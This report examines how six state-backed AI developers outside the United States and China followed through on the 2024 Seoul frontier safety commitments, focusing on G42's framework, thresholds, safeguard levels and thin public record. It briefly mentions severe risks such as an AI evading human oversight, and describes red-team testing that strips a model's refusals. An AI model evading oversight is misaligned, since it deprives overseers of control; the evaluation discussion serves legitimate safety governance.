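# Frontier safety commitments by state-backed AI developers outside the United States and China

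## What the signatories promised in Seoul and how follow-through is measured

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises about how AI developers will handle severe risks from their most capable models. Severe risks are those that could cause very large harm, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. Sixteen developers made the commitments on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted together. The central promise was that each developer would publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit these risks, by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

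Nine of the sixteen signatories are American companies and one, Zhipu AI, is Chinese. The other six are G42, an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi; the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research laboratory also in Abu Dhabi; Naver, South Korea's main search company; Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones and chips; Mistral AI, a French developer of language models; and Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models that sells mostly to businesses. All six have some tie to a government, though two of those ties are weak. The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, so a government with influence over a developer is one of the few parties that could make it keep them. But the same government may also want its national champion to catch up fast, and may be unwilling to slow it down.

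### The text

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the commitments. The text opens with the duty to publish a framework and a list of practices that the signatories accept as good, followed by eight numbered paragraphs. These practices include internal and external red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it behave harmfully), protecting unreleased models against theft, giving outsiders incentives to find and report flaws, and reporting publicly on what a model can and cannot do.

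| Paragraph | What each signatory will do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess the risks of its models across their life, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. Consider results from outside evaluators, its home government among them. |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. Check how close its models come to them, explain how it chose them and give examples. |
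| III | Say how it will find and apply mitigations, meaning safeguards that lower a risk. Examples are changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. |
| IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it. |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of the above, and take account of new standards and science. |
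| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the organisation, and keep reviewing them. |
| VII | Report publicly on how it carries out paragraphs I to VI, unless that would raise risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as its home government. |
| VIII | Explain what part, if any, governments, civil society, academics and the public play in assessing its models and its framework. |

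The strongest promise is in paragraph IV, where the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep its risks below the thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes this as a strong advance commitment that puts prevention ahead of commercial pressure. Its strength depends, however, on paragraph II, under which each signatory sets its own thresholds. The promise to stop cannot apply to a developer that sets no thresholds and may never apply to one that sets them very high.

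Because the science is young, the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", but they must then give the public an update with their reasons. A developer that rewrites its framework and explains why has therefore kept its word, even if the new version is weaker, but quietly dropping a threshold would break the commitment.

The commitments do not define severe risks, though a separate ministerial statement from the same summit gave examples. According to the law firm Freshfields, 27 countries and the European Union cited help with acquiring chemical or biological weapons and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight, and they aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. The commitments also provide for no inspector and no sanction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but told reporters that other regulatory measures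 would "obviously" have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Home governments and the meaning of "frontier"

The Seoul text defines a signatory's home government as the government of the country where the signatory has its headquarters, and gives it three possible roles, each qualified by the words "as appropriate". The government may evaluate models, and the developer should then consider the results (paragraph I). It may give input on where the thresholds lie (paragraph II), which should also fit the international agreements the government has joined. It may also receive the confidential detail that the developer keeps from the public (paragraph VII), either directly or through a body it appoints. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, would be the natural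 body to appoint.

The clauses make most sense if the government is independent of the developer and has no stake in the answer, roughly as a regulator would be. In Abu Dhabi, the government that would comment on TII's thresholds also owns the laboratory. State backing could help here, since an owner can demand test results that a regulator would have to request. It could equally mean that the government's review is no longer an independent check. The public record will not always show which has happened. A state-backed developer might have shared everything with its government under paragraph VII and published nothing, and an outsider would see only that it had published nothing.

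The commitments also define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and every reference to a model in the text is to a frontier model only. Read literally, this excludes any developer whose best model trails the leaders, which at most times has meant all six of the state-backed signatories and several of the American ones. A model that qualifies in May may no longer qualify by December, even if it hasn't changed, because the most advanced models have improved. The text specifies no benchmark, amount of computing power or referee, so each developer decides for itself whether the commitments apply to it.

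The definition of frontier AI gives signatories less excuse for not publishing a framework than for not running every test. The two host governments named the signatories, and the opening paragraph commits all of them to publishing a framework by the Paris summit. If that promise bound only developers already at the frontier, several signatories would have had no obligations under it on the day they signed. A framework is also most useful before a model becomes dangerous, and paragraph II commits developers to monitoring how close they are to a threshold, which presupposes models that are still below it. A developer that has released a mid-sized model can fairly say that the text did not require it to run every test on that model, but that seems no reason not to publish a short framework that says so and states at what point the tests would begin.

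### Kinds of state backing

State backing covers four kinds of ties, and a developer may have several. Ownership means that a government controls the developer and can give it orders. With a minority shareholding, a state fund or public bank has a say in decisions but cannot dictate them. Public money or contracts let a government attach conditions. Political sponsorship is the loosest tie, since leaders promote the developer as a national champion and can withdraw only that support.

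| Developer | Home government | Main ties | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| TII | United Arab Emirates | Ownership: it belongs to the Abu Dhabi government's research council | Strong |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | Minority shareholding by the state investor Mubadala; political sponsorship, with the country's national security adviser as chairman | Strong |
| Mistral AI | France | Minority shareholding by the public bank Bpifrance; public contracts; political sponsorship | Medium |
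| Cohere | Canada | Public money for computing power; political sponsorship | Medium |
| Naver | South Korea | Minority shareholding by the National Pension Service; public contracts | Weak |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Minority shareholding by the National Pension Service | Weak |

The National Pension Service's stakes in the two South Korean entries, Samsung and Naver, are weak evidence about AI policy, because the fund invests the country's retirement savings and holds shares in a large part of the Korean stock market. The government does give some political support to the industry as a whole. In July 2026 President Lee Jae-myung hosted a summit in San Francisco that brought the heads of leading AI developers together with top South Korean business figures, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea President Lee hosts US tech summit* (2026). The government was seeking partners for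 its companies, which is not evidence that it steers any one of them.

All six signatories from outside the United States and China have some kind of state tie, leaving no purely private developer for comparison. This makes the effect of state backing hard to separate from the effect of being based in a smaller AI economy or having weaker models. The best available approach is to compare the six by the strength of their state ties.

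### Four steps of follow-through

Follow-through here has four steps, each with its own basis in the Seoul text. The text has eight paragraphs, so asking only whether a signatory kept its promise would be too coarse.

1. Publishing. The developer has put out a safety framework, and the date shows whether it met the deadline of the Paris summit.
2. Covering severe risks with thresholds. The document deals with very large harms, and it states levels of capability or risk at which the developer must add safeguards or stop (paragraphs II to IV).
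3. Applying the document to released models. The developer has tested its models against the framework and has reported the results (paragraphs I, VI and VII).
4. Keeping it up. The developer reviews the framework as its models improve, and explains in public what it changed and why (paragraph V and the opening).

A developer can complete part of a later step without completing an earlier one. A developer without a framework fails the first step, but it may still test its models thoroughly, which is part of the third. More often, a developer has a framework but does not test thoroughly, because a document costs less than a testing programme.

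For the second step, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, recorded which elements each published framework contains. The December edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. The elements most often missing are therefore those central to the Seoul text. Among the state-backed developers, G42's framework has capability thresholds, while those of Naver and Cohere do not.

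The third step is the hardest to check from outside, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how it can go wrong. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final framework of August 2025 no longer contained those thresholds, so someone reading only that version would not learn that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

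The American leaders are an uneven standard for the fourth step. They revise their frameworks often. By November 2026, METR's index listed nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies by a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally when they approach a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read the findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable replacement. A state-backed developer that has not changed its framework since 2025 has therefore not necessarily done worse than one that has revised its framework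 several times. It matters more whether the framework still fits the developer's models and whether the developer gave reasons for any changes.

### The record of the twenty signatories

The list of signatories grew once. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025 that added organisations. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the American companies Nvidia and Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. They joined three days before the deadline, which was the start of the Paris summit on 10 February.

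*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives that deadline as 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, published a tracker of the promises soon afterwards and concluded that the industry had fallen short, though it credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. Journal of Cyber Policy carried the group's announcement under the title *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

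The fullest record is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list that covers all twenty signatories. On 6 December 2025 it stood as follows.

| Status on 6 December 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu AI |
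| Published something else (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung Electronics (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |

The original sixteen signatories published ten of the twelve frameworks, and the four that joined later published the other two. Of the six state-backed developers, three had published a framework, two had not, and Samsung did not fit clearly into either group.

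The deadline seems to have had most of its effect early. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks in its March edition, a few weeks after the Paris summit, and still twelve in its December edition. Developers that had missed the deadline apparently felt little pressure to catch up. The December edition gives a date of last revision for only four of the twelve developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) and records no update by a state-backed developer.

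Six or eight signatories failed to honour the promise, depending on whether IBM and Samsung are included. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, from November 2025, gives the number as eight of twenty, which fits METR's list only if both companies count as having failed. METR says that IBM's summary is not a safety framework for severe risks, but for Samsung it says only what the company published.

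Later evidence covers some of the twenty and changes little.

| Developer without a framework | Latest dated status |
|---|---|
| Mistral AI, Zhipu AI | Not published, on evidence to 3 June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
| TII, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax | Not published, as of March 2026 (Stelling and colleagues) |
| IBM, Samsung Electronics | Something else published, as of 6 December 2025 (METR) |

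Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, is the one case where the trackers disagree. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), a status table from November 2025, listed the company's framework as published and partly implemented. METR's December 2025 list had it as missing, and the institute's July 2026 edition reversed its earlier entry. "Not published" is better supported. A tracker's yes or no depends on a judgement about what counts as a framework, which also matters for Samsung.

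Some of the American signatories have since signed a newer text. 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, an article for the South Korean news site Newsway, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI met at the White House to sign a joint commitment on frontier responsibilities that includes outside audits and oversight by company boards. None of the six state-backed developers signed it.

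### SaferAI's grades

The most detailed attempt to assess the quality of the published frameworks, rather than just count them, comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published their study in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. TII, Mistral AI and Samsung have no grade because they had published no framework of the kind the study assesses.

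Each criterion comes with a checklist. One checklist includes whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, such as a number of deaths for biological risks or a sum of economic damage for cyberattacks. Graders choose from seven levels: 0% for no mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly complete ones. Hedged language lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria produced 780 judgements, all published with quotations and reasons.

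The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions. Anthropic's scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for example, average to its overall score of 34%.

| Dimension | What it asks | Median | Best single framework | Combined best practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Does the developer look for known and unknown risks, and model how they would lead to harm? | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Does it define how much risk it accepts, with measurable thresholds? | 17% | 28% | 39% |
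| Risk treatment | Does it specify mitigations in advance and check that they work? | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, and what does the public learn? | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. G42 came third with 24%, and Naver came second to last with 10%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a combined best-practice score by taking the highest score any company reached on each criterion and adding these up with the usual weights. A developer that copied the best existing passage on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

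These scores are very low partly because the benchmark is an aspiration borrowed from industries with decades of practice. It asks for things that the Seoul text never mentions, such as a dedicated executive for risk, so a score of 18% does not mean that a developer kept 18% of its promise. Some individual results do bear directly on the promise. Paragraph II says that signatories should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors and explain how they chose them. Stelling and colleagues found that no company documents a process for setting its risk tolerance, and that scores for seeking outside guidance on it were almost all zero. The frameworks thus show little evidence that home governments helped set the thresholds. On paragraph IV, the four best frameworks scored only 50% for a clear policy to stop development when safeguards fall short, and the other eight scored 25% or less.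 Developers look much better in METR's inventory, which records whether such a clause exists but does not grade how firmly it binds them.

The method's makers acknowledge that it grades only the text, so a developer with strong internal practice and a sparse document will score too low, and one with a good document and poor practice will score too high. They also acknowledge that it checks whether a process is present without judging its quality, so a threshold earns points even if it is set too high to catch a dangerous model. Other graders rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, which tracks safety practice more broadly, gives them 5% and 20%.

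According to the study's notes, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a state-backed developer, which it then graded. The graders were not necessarily lenient, and anyone can check their published reasons. The more likely distortion is that a framework written with help from the people who devised the benchmark will tend to contain what the benchmark rewards. METR, which had no part in that grading, found all nine of its common elements in G42's document, which suggests that the high rank reflects real content. Still, the 14-point gap between G42 and Naver is weaker evidence about the two developers than it would be if SaferAI had advised neither.

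The grades also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% applies to a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its public ratings again in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The March figures are best read as describing what the twelve developers had put in writing in the first year or so after the deadline.

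## G42's framework and the conditions attached to American technology

G42 published its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris deadline, and SaferAI graded the framework above those of the other state-backed developers. G42's October 2025 transparency report contains no audit findings and no test results measured against the framework's thresholds. The company depends on American chips and cloud technology supplied under conditions, so the US government may have influenced its conduct more than Abu Dhabi's government did.

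### Ties to Abu Dhabi's rulers

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president. He also chairs the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds. Mubadala, another state fund, has held a stake in G42 since 2020. In 2024 Mubadala and G42 founded MGX, an AI investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. He would therefore be on both sides of any conversation about safety between the state and G42, and there might be no public record of it.

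The state's formal role in G42's safety work is small. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) acknowledges that the country's AI ministry is responsible for overseeing AI. G42's highest body for responsible AI, an executive council, reports to the board and, as required, to shareholders, so both Sheikh Tahnoon and Mubadala could receive its findings. The framework also provides for sharing non-sensitive incident information with government bodies. But Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that G42 had sought guidance from regulators or the public on how much risk to accept.

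### Two thresholds, and the risks left for later

The framework sets capability thresholds for biological and cyber threats. A model crosses the biological threshold if it can enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new biological weapons that could do much more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it can automate powerful attacks that could cause critical damage.

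G42's biological threshold resembles one OpenAI already had. In excerpts METR collected in March 2025, OpenAI's "high" risk level covers help for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. Anthropic's equivalent is easier to test because it compares what funded attackers could do in up to a year with the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. G42 has no such baseline and does not define "powerful" or "critical" for cyberattacks.

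G42 began with a longer list of dangers, which included autonomous operation in specialised fields. It then worked with METR and SaferAI to narrow the list, giving priority to capabilities with a large potential impact that testers could feasibly measure. It may later add thresholds for two more:

- Autonomous operation, where a system makes unsupervised decisions with critical consequences, for example in healthcare or defence.
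- Advanced manipulation, where a system influences people's behaviour or decisions on a large scale.

G42's framework sets no threshold for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for automated AI research. The ministers in Seoul had named chemical weapons and the evasion of human oversight among their examples of severe risk, so G42's thresholds cover only some of the risks the ministers named. G42 plans to consider adding thresholds in its regular reviews, taking account of near misses, expert advice and changes in industry standards.

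G42 has overstated what its framework covers. G42 (2025) listed "autonomous decision-making risks" among those that its thresholds assess in the press release that launched the framework, and repeated this in its transparency report eight months later. The framework itself lists autonomous operation only as a possible future addition.

G42's testing has two stages. In the first, staff run public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. If the results cannot rule out a dangerous capability, they test the model in more depth, trying to bring out its full abilities by fine-tuning it, giving it tools and overcoming its refusals. For biology, they compare its answers about weapons development with those of experts. A more ambitious option is to have people carry out realistic but safe laboratory work with and without the model's help. Models built for Arabic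 or Hindi may also be tested in those languages, which is useful because safeguards trained mainly on English can fail in other languages. G42 also plans to test specialised models trained on DNA, proteins and chemical molecules, which most developers of language models do not build.

Stelling and colleagues point out that none of these tests comes with a score that would trigger safeguards. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same result meant the model had crossed the threshold.

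### Four levels of safeguards

G42 pairs its thresholds with two scales of mitigations. Deployment levels guard against misuse by people with access to a model through G42's products, and security levels guard against theft of the model weights. The table summarizes both scales, using the passages that Stelling and colleagues quote.

| Level | Deployment: aim and main measures | Security: aim and main measures |
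|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards against catastrophic misuse. Model cards, channels for reporting incidents, staff training. | No new protection. G42 may release the weights openly. |
| 2 | Even a determined user cannot reliably get advice on weapons of mass destruction or automate powerful cyberattacks. Real-time filters, later review of stored conversations, robustness tests, phased release. | Theft by a malicious person or organisation, including a state-sponsored one, is highly unlikely. Access by role and location, separated networks, internal and external red-teaming. |
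| 3 | Safeguards resist sophisticated attempts at misuse. Anomaly detection, simulated attacks, red-teaming with subject specialists, phased release. | Security resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights or key algorithmic secrets. Approval by several people for sensitive operations, encryption, regular changes of keys. |
| 4 | Safeguards resist concerted, state-supported attempts at misuse. Measures still to be written. | Security resists concerted, state-supported attempts to steal weights. Measures still to be written. |

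Both thresholds require Level 2 on the deployment and security scales, and G42 must reach that level before a model reaches the threshold. If G42 cannot achieve the deployment level, it must restrict the model's deployment, and if it cannot achieve the security level, it must pause further development of the model's capabilities. These rules are G42's version of the Seoul promise to stop. They are stricter on theft than on misuse because a failure to prevent misuse does not oblige G42 to stop training.

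Levels 3 and 4 are mostly plans. No threshold triggers them yet, and G42 has promised to write a more advanced threshold once a model has crossed one of the first two. It will define the measures for Level 4 only when its models need Level 3. The security aim at Level 4 is almost the same as at Level 3, but slightly narrower because it leaves out algorithmic secrets.

The step from security Level 1 to Level 2 would change G42's conduct most. G42 and its partners have released several models with open weights, which anyone can download. G42 could not release a Level 2 model this way, because it would have to keep the weights from malicious users. Testing before release is essential because developers cannot recall weights once people have copied them.

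### The board, outside review and the timetable

A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees compliance, safety protocols and incident response. G42 named four members in its press release. Andrew Jackson, the company's chief responsible AI officer, led the board. The others were Martin Edelman, general counsel; Adele O'Herlihy, head of responsible AI; and Alexander Trafton, head of technology risk. All four held posts at G42, and none represented the government or the public. Jackson was also chief executive of Inception, the G42 company behind the Jais family of Arabic and English language models, so the board he led might have to hold back models from a business he ran.

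Outside review could make up for some of this. G42 promised annual internal and external audits of its compliance with the framework. These audits would show whether staff ran the tests and reported the results, but not whether the thresholds were sensible. G42 will seek outside advice on the tests and safeguards themselves only "as deemed appropriate".

G42's summary of the framework divides the timetable into three phases. The first six months were for setting up governance, basic security and definitions of capabilities, the next six for expanding safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring, and the period after that for continuous improvement. The first two phases should therefore have ended by August 2025 and February 2026. In *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern over regulation*, published in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, Cabral reported the same schedule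 and G42's promise of internal and public transparency reports.

### An invented example

Suppose G42 trains a language model, Model A, and plans to release its weights openly. The framework would lead to the following steps.

1. Staff run the public biology benchmarks. Model A answers 80% of the questions on one of them correctly. There is no pass mark, so staff must judge whether this rules out a dangerous capability, and they decide that it does not.
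2. Staff run the in-depth tests. They remove Model A's habit of refusing, compare its answers with those of experts, and arrange a safe laboratory trial. Novices with the model complete steps that novices without it cannot. Staff conclude that Model A has crossed the biological threshold.
3. The results go into an internal report for the governance board and G42's executive leadership committee. Such reports on the most advanced models must appear at least every six months.
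4. G42 protects the weights at security Level 2 and gives up the open release. If it cannot reach that level, it pauses work on making Model A more capable.
5. G42 builds the filters and monitoring of deployment Level 2. Testers still extract dangerous advice in one attempt out of 40. G42 has to decide whether that counts as "reliably". If it does, G42 restricts the deployment, but it may go on training the model.
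6. G42 revises the framework to add a more advanced threshold, which would call for stronger safeguards such as those of Level 3.

In the example, G42 should have had Level 2 in place before Model A reached the threshold, but staff did not learn until step 2 that the model had reached it. The rule works only if staff test early and often enough to predict when a model will reach the threshold, and G42 has set no lower score at which preparations must begin.

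G42 could follow all six steps correctly without telling the public that Model A had crossed the threshold, although a revised framework would be a strong hint. The only document that G42 promises to publish with each new model is a model card, which covers intended uses, results on public benchmarks and responsible practices. Stelling and colleagues recommend that G42 also notify the relevant authorities whenever a model crosses a threshold, a duty they did not find in the framework.

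### SaferAI's scores and its conflict of interest

SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, gave it 24% overall, the third-highest score among the twelve frameworks it graded. G42 scored 17% on risk identification, 18% on risk analysis, 24% on risk treatment and 38% on governance, where only Anthropic scored higher. Scores on individual criteria vary much more.

| Criterion | G42 | For comparison |
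|---|---|---|
| External audit | 90% | Anthropic 75% |
| Risk committee of senior managers | 90% | Meta 25% |
| Stated aims for protecting model weights | 90% | Google DeepMind and Meta 75% |
| Clear rule to halt development when safeguards fall short | 25% | Best score 50% |
| Openness about test results | 21% | Anthropic 77% |
| Measures against loss of control | 2% | OpenAI 30% |
| Repetition of capability tests by outsiders | 0% | Anthropic 50% |

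G42 scored highest on criteria it could meet by promising a committee or an audit, and lowest on those that would have required it to show results to outsiders. Its 90% score for external audit is based only on its promise to have one.

SaferAI's conflict of interest as both G42's scorer and its adviser directly affected at least one score. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 50% for third-party validation of its risk models because it had consulted METR and SaferAI. Under the study's published weights, that criterion accounts for about one percentage point of G42's overall 24%, so G42 would still rank ahead of Meta, at 21%, without it. Nobody can calculate how much SaferAI's drafting advice raised the other scores.

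METR found that the framework contains all nine of METR's common elements, but that finding is not fully independent either, because METR also helped draft the framework. Both groups' involvement still counts in G42's favour, because G42 asked critics of the industry for help, named them and accepted a structure that others could check.

### What G42 has done since

The public record for the first year is thin but not empty.

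| Promise | Public record |
|---|---|
| Governance board | Four members named in February 2025; a committee with similar duties described in October 2025; no decisions published |
| Annual transparency report | First one published on 7 October 2025 |
| Annual external audit | Still a plan in October 2025; no audit report on G42's publications page in February 2026 |
| Internal reports on capabilities every six months | None public, and G42 did not promise to publish them |
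| Regular reviews, including annual ones by third parties | No revised framework on G42's website in May 2026 |

The transparency report is mostly about how G42 organises its work on responsible AI. It reports that 92% of full-time employees have taken a basic course on AI risks and ethics, and that an outside company runs an anonymous hotline for concerns. Much of the other work it covers was unfinished. The executive council had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", and the repository that tracks all models under development was new.

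The October report does not mention the governance board by its original name. It describes a "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee" that evaluates and approves frontier and high-risk uses, and seems to call the same body the "RAI Frontier Model & Sensitive Use Case Committee" elsewhere. G42 describes the committee's duties but does not list its members or any case it has decided. The change may be an improvement, since the committee must approve high-risk projects before they go ahead. But G42 did not explain it, and the Seoul commitments ask signatories to explain changes in their approach.

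G42 wrote in October 2025 that it "will conduct" audits every year and promised details on the following pages. Those pages describe auditing only in general terms, as a stage of work, and give no auditor, date or finding. The first year then had four months left. In February 2026, G42's *Publications* page listed four items: the framework, the transparency report, and two pieces on AI and employment. The public cannot tell whether an auditor reported privately, which would be consistent with the promise.

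Neither G42's framework nor its transparency report includes results from testing its models against its thresholds. The transparency report mentions Jais only as a model to which a training programme in Abu Dhabi contributed Arabic data. It does not mention K2 Think, a reasoning model that G42 and Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence had released with open weights a month earlier. K2 Think's technical report does include tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. Those tests measure how the model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas G42's thresholds concern what a model can do once someone has overcome its safeguards.

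Model cards may not close this gap. In October 2025 G42 was still adding information on responsible AI to its cards, which had been mainly technical. Because the framework requires only results on public benchmarks, a card could comply without mentioning the biological or cyber threshold. Joint releases are also difficult because a university that has not signed the Seoul commitments may do most of the work.

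The nearest thing to public testing is the X-Risks Leaderboard, which compares the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. G42 launched it with the framework and presented it as proof that the company was applying the framework. Eight months later, the transparency report presented two other G42 leaderboards, one for medical models and one for Arabic, but did not mention the X-Risks Leaderboard.

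None of this suggests that G42 has released a dangerous model. Jais and K2 Think are much smaller than the leading American systems of their time and probably fall below both thresholds. The unchanged framework is consistent with that, since G42 would have to revise it if a model crossed a threshold. G42 could have settled the question with little effort by publishing a short statement that each model had undergone the preliminary tests and fallen below the thresholds.

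### The case for Washington's influence

G42 has had strong reasons to satisfy the American government. Since 2023 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to the Emirates. In January 2024 the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 itself because of its links to Chinese companies. G42 had already told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and within weeks of the request it had sold its investments in China.

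In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The two companies also gave binding assurances to the US and UAE governments in what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. The New York Times reported that the security arrangement required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and placed protections on the AI products Microsoft shared with it. Five weeks after the announcement, G42 signed the Seoul commitments.

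American terms for exporting chips to the Emirates changed several times in 2025. In January, three weeks before G42 published its framework, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries, including the Emirates. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May and agreed with the Emirati government on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco joined G42 in the first part of the project, Stargate UAE. In November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

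These events are good evidence that Washington changed G42's suppliers, investors and data centres, but much weaker evidence about severe risks. Security conditions concern who can reach chips and model weights, including where the machines are, who rents them, and whether Chinese companies could gain access, whereas rules on severe risk concern what a model can do and whether its developer should release it or stop training. A company could meet every security condition and still publish a model that helps novices make biological weapons. K2 Think illustrates the difference between the two kinds of rules. G42 had removed Chinese hardware to satisfy Washington, yet K2 Think was built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

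G42's framework and the American conditions both cover the protection of model weights. Smith told Reuters in 2024 that Microsoft was considering physically separate areas within data centres, with restricted access, to keep chips and weights safe. G42's security levels serve a similar purpose, with limits on the locations from which staff can access a model and protection against state-supported thieves. American concerns may have influenced these measures, but METR found measures to protect weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks it compared in March 2025, so G42 could have included them without pressure from Washington.

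No public document ties the framework to the American conditions. In the press release, G42 presented it as fulfilling the Seoul commitments and supporting the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI risks. The transparency report gives the same origin. It describes Microsoft as a partner in a research foundation and a laboratory, and lists Microsoft's 2023 voluntary commitments among its references, but mentions neither the assurance agreement nor export licences. Microsoft's announcement listed responsible AI among the subjects the agreement covers. The companies have not published the agreement's full text, so it could contain undisclosed duties on severe risk.

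Washington could also have influenced G42's framework indirectly. A company that needs export licences benefits from looking trustworthy, and drafting a framework with respected non-profits is a fairly easy way to do that. This would explain why G42 published a good framework on time and then gave little evidence of applying it. But American developers that needed no such licences also published frameworks by the deadline, and some of them have been slow to show results too, so G42's behaviour doesn't establish that the need for licences was the cause.

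The Technology Innovation Institute, which the Abu Dhabi government owns outright, is a more informative comparison. It has published no framework. If Abu Dhabi had been determined to make its developers keep the Seoul promise, it could have ordered the institute to do so. G42 therefore probably published its framework for reasons more specific to the company. Its American partners and its need to win foreign customers and investors are two possible reasons. American pressure very likely explains G42's break with Chinese suppliers, but the better-documented influences on its biological and cyber thresholds are the Seoul deadline and help from METR and SaferAI.

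## The Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory without a published framework

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) signed the Seoul commitments on the same day as G42 but has published no safety framework. The Abu Dhabi government owns TII outright, which makes it the clearest test among the six signatories of whether state ownership makes a developer keep its promises. TII has evaluated whether one of its models refuses harmful requests, but there is no known evaluation of whether a TII model could help someone cause severe harm.

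### A laboratory inside the government

TII is the applied research arm of the Advanced Technology Research Council, which Abu Dhabi set up in May 2020. The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced that the institute would have seven research centres, long-term funding and the freedom to make decisions quickly. The centres were for quantum research, autonomous robotics, cryptography, advanced materials, digital security, directed energy and secure systems. None was for language models, which TII took up later and released as the Falcon series.

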